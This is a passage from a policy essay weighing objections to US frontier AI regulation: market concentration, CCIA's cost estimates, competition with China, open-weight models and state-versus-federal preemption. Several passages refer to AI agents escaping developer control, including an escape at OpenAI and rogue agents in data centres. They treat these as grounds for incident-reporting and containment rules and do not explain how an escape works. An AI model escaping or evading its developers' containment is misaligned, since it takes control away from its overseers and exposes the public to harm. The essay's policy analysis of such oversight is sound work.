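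The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology firms they used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these firms for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including those owned by Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

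The GDPR, though, applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' data, while the proposed frontier rules would apply to very few companies. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and those companies can afford an auditor.

Ferguson's own view of the market also weakens the objection. In August he said competition between model developers looked healthy and that he saw bigger risks in the supply of chips, power and construction. If he is right, a new rival's main problem is buying enough chips, and an audit fee will rarely decide whether it can compete.

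Regulation is more likely to shield established developers from competition if it requires approval before deployment. If approval took six months, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while a newcomer had nothing to sell. Large developers could also shape the technical standards to suit their own methods. The signatories of the White House accord already plan to meet and agree on standards without newcomers.

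### The cost to growth

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the US government would save about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

About $39 billion of this comes from cheaper contractors. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive, and that uniform rules would raise AI adoption in professional services by 20%. Multiplying these gives a 3% gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion in federal contracts is $39 billion.

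The other $561 billion is extra tax. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, then assumes the government collects its usual 17.3% of the increase. But the projection covers AI's entire effect on the economy, so by crediting all of it to preemption, CCIA in effect assumes AI will add nothing to GDP if the states keep their laws. If preemption instead raised the gain by 20%, the figure CCIA uses for contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion.

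The estimate is also unstable. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, Trevor Wagener, put the saving at up to $269 billion. Both figures leave out any harm that state laws prevent. They also cover state AI laws of every kind, most of them unrelated to catastrophes, so they don't indicate what a federal law on frontier safety would cost.

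Independent research on the GDPR is more credible, and it does find serious harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. But many of those apps came from small developers, whom the frontier laws exempt. Those laws require paperwork from five or six very rich companies, which is very unlikely to do comparable damage.

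Regulation could cause large economic losses by delaying AI's benefits. In CCIA's version of the Penn Wharton projection, AI adds about $3.2 trillion to GDP over the decade. If a rule pushed all of these benefits back by six months, the economy would lose about $330 billion. To justify that loss on economic grounds alone, the rule would have to cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by more than six percentage points. This probably overstates the cost of a pause, because businesses could keep finding uses for the models they already had. But the loss could also be larger, because Penn Wharton's projection is the lowest of the four that CCIA lists, and Goldman Sachs' is nearly seven times as large.

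People who think the danger is small can reasonably oppose a long pause, because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if the danger is large. The case for a duty to report an escape within 72 hours doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger.

### The race with China

Johnson and Trump argue that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, makes a version of this argument based on safety. He says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American developers to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a rule that slowed American companies could leave Americans less safe.

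China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most chatbots, and companies complete the process before launch. They must also keep their models from producing material that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow it, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content.

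This is a kind of pre-deployment approval, which the United States does not have, but its main purpose is political control. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered an escape like the one at OpenAI. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion article from the New York State Senate, argues that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has caught up anyway. Regulation and rapid progress can therefore coexist, though Chinese developers might have progressed faster without the rules.

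In September, the US and China also agreed to hold regular discussions on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Bessent later said he expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Trump announced the next day that they would also set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

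None of this binds a developer yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is harder because China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up.

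The objection that regulation would help China catch up is stronger against rules that slow American developers more. If they had a six-month lead, a three-month pause that China ignored would halve it. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. For a company that produces two new models a year, the waits would total four to six months a year, though its staff could work with the older model in the meantime. A rule requiring incident reports would cause much less delay, since a report takes a few employees a few days.

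Another risk of transparency is that a rival could learn how a model works from a published report. The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, but a government file on how American AI agents escape would be an obvious target for Chinese spies. Officials would have to protect it about as carefully as a developer protects its research secrets.

Incident reporting could make an agreement with China easier. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government couldn't warn China about an escaped AI agent, for example, unless someone had reported the escape to US officials.

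The United States can also protect its lead by means other than weaker safety rules. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. If those limits work, American developers can accept some delay with less risk of losing their lead.

### Models that anyone can download

A law that binds five American companies may not reach the developers of open-weight models. Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some take relatively little computing to train. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, according to DeepSeek's published figures. That is about 3% of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and SB 53.

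Critics can argue that rules for the leading developers would only delay the danger, because the best open-weight models are just four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

What those months are worth depends on how quickly defenders use them. Suppose a closed model reveals a large set of software flaws to defenders, and criminals get an equally capable open-weight model some months later. The share of the flaws still open by then would be:

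| Time defenders need to repair half of the remaining flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A large bank might be in the top row and a small water utility in the bottom one. A four-month delay does little for the utility unless somebody also pays for the repairs, so this objection is partly an argument for spending on defensive security alongside regulation. A few months would help even less against biological weapons. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast.

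The gap between closed and open-weight models also limits how long approval can usefully take. If a regulator held back a closed model for six months to keep its hacking skills from criminals, and open-weight models were four months behind, criminals could get those skills from an open-weight model two months before the regulator had finished. The gap might widen somewhat if the closed model stayed private, because some developers train open-weight models on the outputs of closed ones.

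The objection is weakest for loss of control. A dangerous new ability normally appears first inside a leading company, where thousands of agents may be running before anyone outside has seen the model. A rule on containment or monitoring applies at that stage. It would not stop someone from carelessly running an equally capable open-weight model four months later, but by then developers and officials would have learned something from the first case. For misuse, much of the objection still holds, and no national law on closed models can fully answer it.

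### Fifty sets of rules

Companies that accept federal rules often still object to state ones. Schruers says that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements. He cites online safety, where some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He argues that such conflicts hurt small companies most and may lead them to withdraw from difficult states. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

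As a remedy, these companies want preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than it does, or a floor, which stops them only from requiring less. For example, a federal law might give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while one state gives them 24 hours and another gives them 15 days. A ceiling would replace both state limits with the federal 72 hours, while a floor would replace only the 15-day limit.

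Attempts at preemption since 2025 have become steadily narrower:

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Clause for the annual defence bill | Would have nullified AI-specific rules | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force, but can't repeal a state law |
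| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | No state laws on how companies build models, for three years | Split into 11 bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ceiling on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Not passed |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Floor | Full text not published |

The ten-year moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them. Senator Ted Cruz, its Senate sponsor, revised it to work through federal broadband funding after the Senate's rules adviser raised concerns. The Center for American Progress (2025) thought the new wording probably still put states that regulated AI at risk of losing funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Some of the resistance came from Republicans, and it continued when the idea returned in the defence bill. According to Reason (2025), Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip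 Roy opposed that version as federal overreach.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of the broadband money. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. A court can strike down a state law, but only on grounds already in the Constitution or in a law passed by Congress.

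Federal pressure can affect state AI laws even without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had decided the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection for frontier AI. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

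Supporters of preemption can point out that Congress has often set a single standard for an industry that operates nationwide. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a coalition of groups, asks for limited, temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting framework. But the states would lose their powers at once, and the framework might never come. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the June proposal a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor into a ceiling.

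The states' best argument for acting first is that California had a frontier law in force before Congress had voted on one, and Congress can now copy whatever works. But Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. This division is sensible because a rogue agent in a Californian data centre can do as much damage in Ohio as in California, and few states could afford to test a frontier model.

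The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is so far quite small. The laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble one another, and Fiefia's bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. The laws would conflict only if one state forbade what another required. The frontier laws don't apply to small businesses, which have more reason to worry about state AI laws in general. According to Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, 65% of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state AI laws.

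Trahan's floor would prevent a weak federal law from making people less safe, but it could leave companies with much of the variation in state rules that they complain about. It may also be unclear which law is more protective. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only after someone is hurt, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses. If courts compared whole laws, either might count as more protective. If they compared them duty by duty, a developer would have to report injuries within 24 hours and near misses within 72.
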